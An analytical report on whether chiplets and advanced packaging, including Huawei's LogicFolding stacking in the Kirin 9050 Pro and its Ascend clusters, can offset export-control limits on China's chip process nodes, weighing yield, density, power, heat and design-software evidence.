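# Can chiplets and advanced packaging let China get around limits on chip process nodes?

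## What chiplets are and why they look like a way around the restrictions

Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that work together inside one package as if they were a single chip. Semiconductor companies everywhere use them because one large chip on the newest manufacturing process has become very expensive to design and make. Chinese companies have a further reason to use them, because US-led export controls keep them from the machines and foundries (contract chip factories) that produce the densest chips. Chinese engineers, investors and Huawei argue that combining several older-generation chips, side by side or in a stack, can make up for this lost access.

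Whether chiplets let China get around the controls depends on what "getting around" means, which people in the debate often leave open. Getting around them in performance means that one package of older chips does as much work per second as a leading chip, whatever the package costs to make and run. Getting around them in efficiency means that the package does this for about the same power and money. Getting around them in output means that Chinese factories together produce as much computing power in a year as their rivals' factories do.

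These aims can conflict. If a Chinese package needs four pieces of silicon where a rival's needs one of the same size, it may reach the rival's speed, but a foundry with a fixed supply of wafers will make only a quarter as many packages. Stewart Randall, a consultant who wrote on Chinese packaging for TechNode in March 2024, asked whether extra area and power matter "from a national security perspective as long as the result is the same". They may not matter for a few military or research machines, but they do for a country that wants millions of AI processors. TechInsights considers the question at that larger scale in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), asking whether larger foundry capacity and advanced packaging together could offset the limits on Chinese computing power.

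### Dies, nodes and packages

A foundry prints circuits on a silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into dies. A process node, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, is a generation of manufacturing technology. The number is a label for density and efficiency, not an actual length. A newer node fits more transistors into each square millimetre, and each transistor uses less energy. According to *Chiplet*, a report from the Chinese brokerage TF Securities (潘, 2023), the American chip designer AMD reported twice the transistor density when it moved its processors to 7 nm, along with either half the power at the same performance or 25% more performance at the same power.

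Lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, expose a field of at most 33 by 26 millimetres, so a single die rarely exceeds about 800 mm². The largest processors are already close to that size. A designer who wants more silicon has to use more than one die, and the connections between the dies then matter a great deal.

Ordinary packaging protects a die and wires it to a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins dies with connections far denser than a board's. In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a shared layer of very fine wiring. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, sells a version called CoWoS, which usually places the processor next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), itself a stack of memory dies. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* explains that an AI processor may need several terabytes of data per second, and that a circuit board's wires are too coarse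 to carry that much.

3D stacking puts dies on top of one another and connects them vertically. Tiny solder bumps can make the joints. Hybrid bonding instead joins copper directly to copper, so connections can sit a few micrometres apart or closer. It allows roughly ten times as many connections in the same area, according to *先进封装，正在接过摩尔定律的下一棒* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Huawei's LogicFolding goes further by splitting the circuits of one processor across two bonded layers.

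Designers can also make each part of a system at the process node that suits it. AMD's second-generation EPYC server processors combined one 14 nm input/output die with eight 7 nm computing dies. This approach lets a country short of advanced wafers reserve them for the circuits that need them.

*Heterogeneous Integration* (Beica, 2026) describes joining separate dies as a central strategy for the whole industry, not just China. Beica works for Rapidus, a Japanese venture that is also pursuing the newest nodes.

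### What the controls took away

Huawei designs its own processors but used to rely on TSMC to make the best of them. In May 2020 the United States restricted the use of American technology to produce Huawei's designs, and it tightened the rule that August. TSMC uses American tools, so Huawei lost its foundry. That December, the United States added SMIC, China's leading foundry, to its Entity List of restricted companies.

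SMIC could not simply take TSMC's place. The finest nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, cannot sell them to China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and repeat the printing steps to get finer features, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips this way, in generations the industry calls N+2 and N+3.

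On 7 October 2022, the United States introduced new rules restricting chipmaking equipment. According to 潘's summary, they covered equipment for making logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nm and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

That list did not include packaging. Randall put the mainland's share of the world packaging market at about 38% and called packaging the only part of the chip supply chain in which China led. Much of China's packaging work was conventional, however, and later controls covered the high-bandwidth memory that an AI package needs.

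### Yield

The best-established benefit of chiplets concerns yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Suppose that a process leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre. The figure is illustrative and describes no particular foundry. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die escapes them all is

yield = e^(−area × defect rate)

An 800 mm² die has an area of 8 cm², so its yield is e^(−1.6), or about 20%. A 200 mm² die yields e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The foundry therefore has to process nearly 4,000 mm² of silicon to get one good large die, but only about 1,200 mm² to get four good small ones with the same total area.

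The saving comes entirely from testing. Without it, a set of four small dies would all work only 0.67⁴ of the time, or about 20%, the same as for the large die. Testing lets the manufacturer discard bad dies before assembly, so a single defect wastes one small die instead of all 800 mm² of the large one.

Splitting a die also helps most when the process is poor. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the large die yields 67% and the small one 90%, so the small die's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to about 1.35. A foundry that has to push DUV machines to their limits therefore has more to gain from chiplets than TSMC has on a mature line.

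Real defects tend to cluster, which reduces the effect. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chiplet designs, calculates yield as (1 + DS/c)^(−c), where D is the defect density, S the die area and c a measure of clustering. With c set at 2, the two dies in the example yield 31% and 69%, and the advantage falls to a little over twofold. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses the same type of model to account for clustering.

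Assembly failures then offset some of the gain. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 96% of four-die packages will work, but only 37% of packages with a hundred dies will, and every failure wastes good silicon. These percentages are a rough guide. *Chiplet Actuary* warns that simple multiplication does not describe the more complicated production flow of a multi-die package. Chiplets also need extra area for the circuits that link them. When AMD divided its first Zen server processor into four dies, total area rose by 10%, but manufacturing cost fell by 40%, according to 潘.

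Chiplets make it cheaper to use large amounts of silicon, but they don't change the transistors. A 14 nm transistor draws as much power in a chiplet as in a large die.

### Changing lanes

Chinese interest in chiplets grew quickly after 2020. Inquirer's *Chip wars*, a Reuters investigation from July 2023, counted at least 20 central and local policy documents that mentioned them, up from hardly any before 2021. Yang Meng, chairman of the Shenzhen startup Chipuller, told Reuters that in this technology "U.S.-China competition is on the same starting line". Chipuller had a product to promote and had acquired the chiplet patents of zGlue, a struggling Silicon Valley company (The Japan Times, 2023).

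Two slogans recur in Chinese writing on chiplets. 弯道超车, "overtake on the bend", means passing the leader while its progress slows, in this case because each new node costs more. 换道超车, "change lanes to overtake", means taking a different technical route, so that a lead in lithography no longer decides who is ahead. The second is the stronger claim, because it implies that packaging can substitute for more advanced nodes.

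Stockbrokers' reports used both "overtaking on the bend" and "changing lanes" to describe chiplets. *CHIPLET* (蒋, 2022), an August 2022 report from Zheshang Securities, called them a way to replace advanced processes and used the first phrase. A March 2023 report from TF Securities mostly used the second, though the older phrase appears once. It also repeated, without any supporting measurement, the boldest claim of the period, by the secretary-general of a Chinese interconnect alliance, that packages of 28 nm chips could compare with 16 nm or even 7 nm products.

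Both reports were written to recommend shares, namely those of the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics and of VeriSilicon, a Shanghai-listed company that sells chip designs and design services. Their main examples also support a weaker claim than the one in their headlines. Apple's M1 Ultra joined two 5 nm dies, Huawei's Kunpeng 920 was a 7 nm product, and Intel's Ponte Vecchio used 5 nm computing dies from TSMC, so these chips show what packaging adds to good transistors. AMD's first EPYC did use 14 nm dies, but it is evidence that chiplets lower cost, not that they can match a newer node.

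VeriSilicon's founder, Dai Weimin (Wayne Dai in English), was among the most prominent advocates of chiplets. "Chiplet has significant meaning to China for solving choke points," he told a conference in 2022, as quoted by Pan in *Tech war*. His proposal was narrower than that. He wanted China to build up a "strategic stock" of chiplets that sanctions might later cover, and combine them into processors when needed. Such a stockpile would help only until it ran out. At the 2024 ICCAD design conference, Dai presented good design blocks, design skill and packaging as the three essentials of chiplet technology. JW Insights, a Chinese trade outlet, noted for each one that VeriSilicon could supply it. *Chiplet 背景下的接口技术与标准化* (王, 沙 and 王, 2022) presented global leadership as the eventual reward for China's chip industry. Its first author had founded a company that works on chiplets and the interfaces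 between them.

The Chinese state formally backed the idea in July 2023, when the National Natural Science Foundation of China opened a research programme on integrated chips. The call, reprinted by JW Insights (2023), sought a new way to raise chip performance ten- to a hundredfold using China's own processes. *集成芯片前沿技术科学基础重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), the call for 2026, repeats this aim and adds the goal of a prototype with at least 100 chiplets that outperforms mainstream processors made two process generations ahead. It sets no limit on the prototype's power use or cost, so even full success would get around the restrictions only in performance. Funding is modest, at most about 59 million yuan for the year's projects.

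Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, changed his view more than anyone. In 2022 he called chiplets "complementary" to advanced processes, not a replacement for them. At ICCAD 2024 he said the situation had changed and China should pay more attention to design techniques that do not depend on advanced processes. In November 2025 he told an industry summit that 14 nm logic hybrid-bonded to 18 nm DRAM could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm processors, with 85% less energy and at 57% of the cost of conventional solutions. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes* gives a translation.

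Wei's argument depends more on memory than on the number of dies. Placing DRAM directly against the processor means data travels less, and moving data takes much of the energy in AI work. The engineering idea is serious, but the numbers are harder to judge, because Wei did not say in the speech which "traditional architectures" the savings are measured against, and Tom's Hardware found no evidence that such a chip exists. Wei also described a "fully home-grown supply chain" (quoted in TrendForce, 2025). But the October 2022 tool controls cover both 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM, so the plan needs machines that China already has or can build.

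### Early doubts

Chinese specialists objected to this idea from the start. In an article for JW Insights, Gao quoted Huang Letian of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, who thought China should pursue advanced packaging but not make chiplets the goal. Huang said chiplets exist to reduce the cost and raise the yield of advanced processes, so for a country with no such process and weak packaging "it is absurd to talk about chiplet". Part of this argument is weak, because splitting a chip also raises the yield of an older process with many defects. But his objection does hold against the stronger claim that splitting a chip can replace an advanced process. Chen Qi, another specialist in the article, said people who expected chiplets to get China past the restrictions were wrong.

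Wang Qidong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that using packaged 14 nm chips for the functions of a 7 nm chip could raise power consumption by 40%. He was quoted in Communications Today's *Tech war*, a reprint of the 2022 article that quoted Dai. AMD's figures for its move to 7 nm suggest a larger penalty, about double the power for equal performance. Wang added that nobody yet knew how to control the cost. The same article pointed to China's dependence on foreign electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design and check chips. Wu Huaqiang, a dean at Tsinghua, took a middle position, saying that chiplets could give China a "strategic buffer" and better data-centre chips while it remained behind TSMC.

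Randall objected that companies with access to the newest nodes can also use advanced packaging, so China would still be catching up if it matched them only in packaging. Before the debate took off, 中国电子报, an industry newspaper, had observed in *巨头竞逐Chiplet* (2021) that advanced packaging and advanced nodes were merging.

Some American analysts were more impressed. In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS two years after the October 2022 rules, William Reinsch endorsed the view that chiplet systems can perform like leading-edge ones "without any access to the advanced manufacturing technology required to make such chips". The finished products he cited were a flash memory chip and a cryptocurrency miner. Both used hybrid bonding well, but neither does the work of a leading AI processor.

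### The argument, premise by premise

*高算力芯片未来技术发展途径*, a review by Yao, Song and colleagues at Tsinghua, expresses a chip's computing power in terms of four quantities: its data connections, the computing power each transistor provides, the density of transistors and the area of the chip. The controls limit density. Advocates of chiplets propose to raise the other three with more silicon in each package, closer connections and designs that waste less effort on moving data. This would get China around the controls only if certain conditions hold.

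1. Older dies, joined or stacked closely enough, can deliver the performance of a leading die, and the package can get rid of the heat.
2. Where a single package falls short, many weaker processors in a network can do the work of fewer strong ones, as Huawei's clusters are meant to.
3. The extra silicon, assembly and electricity cost no more than China can afford.
4. China can obtain the packaging equipment, high-bandwidth memory and design software, at home or abroad.
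5. Chinese foundries can make enough good dies to put several into each package.
6. Rivals who apply the same packaging to better dies do not pull away faster than China catches up.

A bypass in performance requires premise 1 to be true, and premise 4 to hold well enough for some working packages to be built. A bypass in efficiency requires a much stronger claim than premise 3, because the added overhead would have to shrink almost to nothing. A bypass in output could work even if premise 1 is false, provided that premises 2 to 5 hold at the scale of a national industry. How long any of these would last depends on premise 6.

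## Whether stacking can make up for older transistors

Huawei has made the most detailed case for the first premise, that closely stacked older dies can match a leading one. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who heads its semiconductor business, told a conference in Shanghai that Huawei's high-end chips would reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). China's best process at the time was SMIC's 7 nm-class N+3. Huawei has since put one stacked chip on sale, a phone processor, so outsiders can check part of its argument.

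The target is based on the "tau scaling law", which He Tingbo proposed as a successor to Moore's law in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026). Tau (τ) is the time an operation takes, from a transistor switching in picoseconds to a data centre answering in seconds. She argues that engineers should measure progress by how much they shorten these times, and that smaller transistors are only one way to do it. In her notation, τ shrinks each year by a factor α, which she puts at about 1.3 for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. She based these rates on production experience in the May version of the paper, but in the July revision she calls them expectations for the next ten years, as ZeR0 (2026) pointed out in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*.

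It is hard to think of a measurement that would refute the law, since α differs for every application, so the law is better read as a design goal. Kitty Fok, an analyst quoted in Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), saw it as a summary of existing industry trends, though apparently the first attempt by a company to turn them into one theory. The engineering behind the law is more specific, and much of it concerns wires.

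### Shorter wires

A wire's resistance and its capacitance, or ability to store charge, both grow with length, so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Making the wire 20% shorter cuts the delay by 36%. Designers usually break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which keep the delay closer to proportional to length but take up space and use power.

Wires also waste energy, because the circuit has to charge them whenever a signal changes:

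switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

A shorter wire has less capacitance, and its signal arrives sooner. A designer can use the spare time to lower the voltage. Transistors then switch more slowly, but power falls with the square of the voltage.

On an ordinary chip, the transistors all lie in one plane. The slowest chain of circuits between two storage elements, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. LogicFolding splits such paths between two dies joined face to face by hybrid bonding, so a signal can cross vertically instead of travelling a long way sideways. Typical wires in a processor core became 20% shorter and some critical ones 70% shorter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), which summarised another paper by He Tingbo, from September. In one block, the number of clock-signal buffers fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

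The bonds have to be very close together for this to work. He Tingbo divides the bond spacing by the spacing of the top metal wires on each die, which is about 0.72 µm, and calls the result the gear ratio. If the ratio is high, signals have to travel sideways to reach a bond, and designers can do little more than move whole blocks to the other layer. She considers folding worthwhile below a ratio of about 3. Near 1, the second die behaves almost like another layer of wiring, and designers could split a block gate by gate.

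Huawei's first product has a bond spacing of 1.5 µm, a ratio of about 2.1. This allows about 440,000 bonds per square millimetre, or 53 million over the whole chip, consistent with the "more than 50 million" reported in 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. Only a little over 5 million of them carry signals. Test chips for 2027 have a spacing of 1 µm, and Huawei wants to reach 0.72 µm within three years. Each bond adds some resistance and capacitance, so folding helps only where it saves more delay than the bonds add.

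### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the chip on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). He Tingbo's papers call it Kirin 2026 and compare it with the Kirin 9030 Pro, an unstacked N+3 chip from the year before. Maximum clock speed rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, and density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. At equal performance, power fell by 66% in the NPU, the part that runs AI models, by 58% in the graphics processor (GPU) and by 41% in the fastest CPU core.

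All of these figures come from Huawei. Geekerwan, a video channel that reviews electronics, had a laboratory slice the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the upper die does the computing and appears to use N+3, while the lower die holds cache, input/output circuits and clock generators and appears to use the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes. Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die, which link the chip to the package beneath it and are separate from the millions of bonds between the dies. The space around the vertical connections takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

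Die photographs from the analysis firm Kurnal Insights match this account. They show a logic die and a die of SRAM, the fast memory in caches, each measuring 120.65 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

So this chip mostly stacks logic on memory, and "logic on logic" overstates it. AMD already sells 3D V-Cache processors, which add extra cache on a separate bonded die to an otherwise complete processor. Huawei's design goes further, because each major block of the Kirin spans both dies, and the fastest CPU core has its first- and second-level caches directly beneath it. Xu Songyu, a Huawei chip manager, told 雷峰网 that the route between a core and these caches is a typical critical path, so this is a sensible place to fold. But the design doesn't test whether two layers of busy logic can run on top of each other, which the longer-term plan requires. He Tingbo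 calls the first version "deliberately conservative".

It also takes a lot of silicon. The two dies total 241 mm², 72% more than the Kirin 9030's area of about 140 mm², although half of the two-die total can come from the older N+2 process.

Stacking also lowers yield, because Huawei bonds whole wafers together and a bad die may be attached to a good one. Huawei therefore loses the saving from testing dies before assembly. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 79% of dies this size would work, but only 62% of the pairs. He Tingbo reports a yield of about 100% with spare connections, which seems to refer to the bonding alone. An online analyst quoted by IT之家 suspected that overall yield was still low, because within the Mate 90 series Huawei uses the chip only in the most expensive phones.

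### Counting the transistors

Huawei calculates density with a simple formula:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and cell height is the height of the rows in which designers arrange logic. The formula has a 2 in it because each gate position in a row holds a pair of transistors. A teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm on the Kirin 9030. With those values, the formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, close to Huawei's figure of 155 million.

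This is an upper limit, because real circuits leave gaps between cells. SemiAnalysis uses a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element, which gives 113 million for the same process. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, reaches 108 million. SMIC has therefore matched a TSMC node that is several generations old, without EUV but with more printing steps and at higher cost.

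Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9050 Pro counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Per square millimetre of silicon, the figure is 119 million, 23% lower than for the flat chip. Multiplying the densities by the chip areas suggests, very roughly, that the stacked chip has a third more transistors than the flat one but uses 72% more silicon. Counting by footprint makes sense for a phone, where space is short, but is misleading for a country with a limited supply of wafers.

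| Chip | Layers | Huawei's formula (million per mm²) | SemiAnalysis's measure (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025 | 1 | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026 | 2 | 238 | about 175 (converted) |
| Huawei's plan for 2031 | 2 or more | 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 2 | – | 460 |

The last row applies the same count to a rival chip, the MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a die from TSMC's 2 nm generation on one from its 3 nm generation. Ahmad and Wagner put it at a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in 2026, well above the 295 million they give for Huawei in 2031. That 295 million appears to be He Tingbo's own target of 400 million converted to their measure. Her paper gives the date as 2031 in one passage and as 2026 to 2035 in another. Ahmad and Wagner think the planned jump in 2031 would need a third layer, some use of EUV or much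 more aggressive DUV printing. A "1.4 nm-equivalent" chip of this kind would use two or three layers of Huawei's silicon to match one layer of a rival's.

SMIC's N+3 process is 38% behind Intel's densest 18A cells in transistor density. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* says the Kirin 9030 Pro, made on N+3, has 10% higher transistor density than Intel's newest processors, made on 18A. But the SemiAnalysis measurement behind that claim covers only the lowest layer of wiring, where SMIC's lines are 32.5 nm apart and Intel's are 36 nm apart.

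Huawei may not remain the only company using LogicFolding. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that the American phone-chip designer Qualcomm will license the patents behind it (cited in Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Such a deal would reflect well on Huawei's engineers, but Qualcomm has access to TSMC's newer nodes, and if it uses the method there, Huawei's relative gain will shrink.

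### Where the power savings come from

Huawei lowered the CPU core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 V. Because power varies with the square of voltage, this alone cuts power by 33%, most of the reported 41% reduction. To account for the rest, the core would have to switch about 12% less capacitance for the same work, which is plausible if wires are 20% shorter.

Folding makes some of the voltage reduction possible, but a new core design could also do so. In He Tingbo's September paper, the new core matches the old one's performance at a 9% lower clock speed, so it does about 10% more work per cycle. 雷峰网 attributes Huawei's gains to both folding and a new architecture. Huawei would have to build the same core flat and folded to separate the effect of folding from that of the new design.

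The NPU result depends even more on a change of design. At the same 29 trillion operations per second, its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 V, which accounts for a 58% power saving out of the total 66%. The voltage could fall that far because the clock ran 63% slower, and the NPU maintained its throughput by doing 2.7 times as much work in each cycle. Tian Feng, a Chinese technology analyst, said that four large cores had replaced one large and two small ones. A flat chip can also save power by running more hardware at a lower speed, if it has the area. Folding provides that area within a phone's limits, but Huawei has to use more silicon.

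The wording of the CPU claim also changed, from a 41% gain in power efficiency in the May version to a 41% cut in power at equal performance in the July version. A 41% gain in efficiency would cut power by only 29%. ZeR0 lists the change among the corrections to the data.

Huawei measures all its gains against its own earlier chip, which was far behind the leaders. Ahmad and Wagner report that the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 W, while one of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster on integer calculations at 1 W. A 41% cut would bring Huawei's core down to 2.7 W, but Apple's would still do more than three times as much work per unit of energy. Small cores have an advantage in this comparison, but the main core of Apple's M1, from 2020, was also 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. If the 25% gain in CPU performance that Huawei now reports applies to its fastest core,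 the M1 would still be about 25% faster.

Some of this gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which Ahmad and Wagner find are a few generations old, rather than from the manufacturing process. The investment research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, estimates a smaller gap, with Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous generation. Graphics may explain part of the difference between the estimates, because Huawei had already caught up further in that area. By either estimate, folding has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

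### Heat

Engineers usually object that stacking traps heat. Two layers produce heat in the same footprint, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. He Tingbo's September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, argues in response that a folded chip can produce less heat.

Her figures support this at equal performance. The CPU core takes up 37.5% less area than before, which would have raised heat per square millimetre by 60% if power had stayed the same. Because power fell by 41%, heat per square millimetre fell by about 6%. In the NPU it fell by 73%. In the digital signal processor, however, power fell by only 25% while area fell by 40%, so heat per square millimetre rose by 24%. Huawei reports that a redesign for 2027 has solved this problem.

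Huawei also avoided folding high-power circuits and placed the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily, as 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) describes. The teardown suggests that the chip stays cool for another reason, because the layer beneath the logic is cache, which usually produces much less heat. Two stacked computing layers would be harder to cool.

The reply is weaker at full speed. Scaling Huawei's figures back up to 1.1 V and 3.1 GHz implies that the new core draws about 9% more power than the old one did at its maximum, from less than two-thirds of the area. Heat per square millimetre would then be roughly 75% higher. This estimate ignores current that leaks through idle transistors, but it is consistent with He Tingbo's warning that τ is "a time law, not a joule law". Designers can use a given time saving to increase speed or to reduce power, but not both.

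Phones also run on a few watts, while large AI processors use hundreds, which makes stacked AI chips harder to cool. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until around 2030.

### Design software

He Tingbo considers design software the most important investment for the next decade. Ordinary EDA programs place circuits on a plane, but full LogicFolding needs programs that can assign each small cell to a layer, arrange both layers together and check the timing of every signal that crosses between them. The timing check is difficult because the two wafers come from separate batches, sometimes from different nodes, and their transistors differ in speed. A signal may arrive too late on one pair of dies and too early on another. He Tingbo says Huawei's own preliminary tools give useful results, but that the complete set still has to be built.

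American companies, above all Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the existing software. Ahmad and Wagner write that the United States restricted EDA tools for advanced chips in 2022, but not those for more mature chips. In 2025 it imposed a much broader ban, then lifted it within two months as part of a trade deal involving rare earths. Chinese designers regained access, except for Huawei, which is still excluded because it remains on a US trade blacklist.

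Huawei released several phone processors on N+2 and N+3 while cut off from American design tools, and the Kirin 9050 Pro shows that its software can handle at least selective folding. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one standard cell library in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC's customers can choose between a dense and a fast one. They think China's limited design software is probably part of the reason.

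Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for laying out LogicFolding chips, but it covers only one new step and is far from replacing everything Synopsys or Cadence sells. Shanghai Securities News reported in July that people in the industry expect Huawei to open its design rules gradually so that commercial Chinese suppliers can adapt their 3D tools. American suppliers' existing tools would not fully solve Huawei's problem either, because tools made for flat chips handle paths between dies poorly. Huawei is therefore not as far behind in this new kind of software as it is in EDA generally, but its density plan depends on tools that nobody has finished.

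## Whether many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones

A phone has to get all its performance from one package, but an AI data centre can use more packages. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, described this approach in an interview that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, put on its front page on 10 June 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, translates him as saying that Huawei's single chips were still one generation behind American ones, and that the company used "cluster computing to compensate for single chips".

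Ren at first said only that the results were good enough for practical use, but later in the interview he said that "with stacking and clustering, our computing outcomes match the state of the art". For AI chips, the stronger claim depends almost entirely on clustering, because they are years away from using LogicFolding.

### The Ascend processors

Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each in one package with HBM. Huawei designed it, but much of the silicon came from abroad. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every Ascend 910B and 910C that investigators had taken apart by then contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through the company Sophgo.

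Huawei's Ascend 950, its main product of 2026, depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of only about 400 mm² each. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the 910C's larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the 950's. SMIC would have to process about 5,000 mm² of silicon for each 910C at that rate, but only about 1,800 mm² for each 950.

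Huawei accepted less computing power in its 950 chip than in the older 910C, by Epoch AI's measure. AI processors are rated in operations per second, and one PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so their ratings are higher at 4-bit precision than at 8-bit or 16-bit. Epoch AI compares chips by dividing their 8-bit speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, or about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so it is compared at 16 bits and counts as 0.76. The 950 does better than its score suggests with models that tolerate 4-bit numbers.

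Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same computing dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, and the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 TB per second.

In September 2026 Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters. It should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, with twice the 950's computing power, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 to gain only about 20% in density from SMIC's next process. Most of the planned improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

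### The edge problem

More silicon in a package needs more data. In a 2.5D package, the memory and network connections sit around the logic dies, and their signals have to enter through the edges. He Tingbo describes the consequence for a square die with sides of length N:

computing power ∝ N²

memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and power supply ∝ N

Doubling the length of a square die's sides gives it four times the computing power but only twice the bandwidth, so each unit of computing gets half as much data. Joining dies side by side doesn't solve this, because the edges where they meet are no longer free for outside connections. Arranging four square dies in a two-by-two block leaves only eight of their sixteen sides free.

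He Tingbo proposes moving the connections from the edges of the die to its surface. Memory bonded directly above or below the logic can connect across the whole face of the die, so bandwidth also grows with N². In her paper, she projects that the Ascend 990 will introduce LogicFolding around 2030 and that this kind of stacking will be the main source of progress from then until 2035. Stacking only logic on logic would make the problem worse, because it adds computing power without adding edge length for connections.

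Her claim that the edge problem is why 2.5D scaling is stalling is too strong for the next few years, because each millimetre of edge can still carry more data. Nvidia raises memory bandwidth from 8 TB/s in its Blackwell processors to 22 TB/s in their successor, Rubin. Huawei itself plans to raise it from 4 TB/s in the 950DT to 14.4 TB/s in the 970, before it folds any AI chip.

The edge problem is also worse for strong chips than for weak ones. Huawei's 950DT has 2 TB per second of memory bandwidth for each PFLOPS of 4-bit computing, while Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell processor, has about 0.6 TB per second. Huawei's approach has a technical advantage here because many small processors have more total edge than a few large ones.

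Folding a large AI chip will be much harder than folding a phone chip. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of pairs bonded without testing. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, the figures would be about 35% and 12%. To make such a chip in quantity, Huawei would have to greatly reduce defects or test dies before bonding them.

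### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, is the best-documented test of Ren's claim. It connects 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks. Patel and colleagues compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell processors in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing power (16-bit) | 300 PFLOPS | about 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
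| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity | about 49 TB | about 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Electricity | about 580 kW | about 140 kW | 4.1 |

The electricity ratio is theirs, but the kilowatt figures are a rough estimate based on about 1.5 kW per processor, including its share of the servers and network. Epoch AI's figures for a large Huawei data centre imply that value.

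Clustering made Huawei's CloudMatrix system faster than Nvidia's rack and gave it much more memory. But for each unit of computing, it needed about 2.5 times as much electricity and about 2.5 times as much logic silicon. In total, it contained about 510,000 mm² of logic silicon, against roughly 120,000 mm² in Nvidia's rack. The silicon figures don't include defective dies. Most of the dies in Huawei's system also seem to have come from TSMC, so CloudMatrix is better evidence of Huawei's engineering than of what China can make without foreign foundries.

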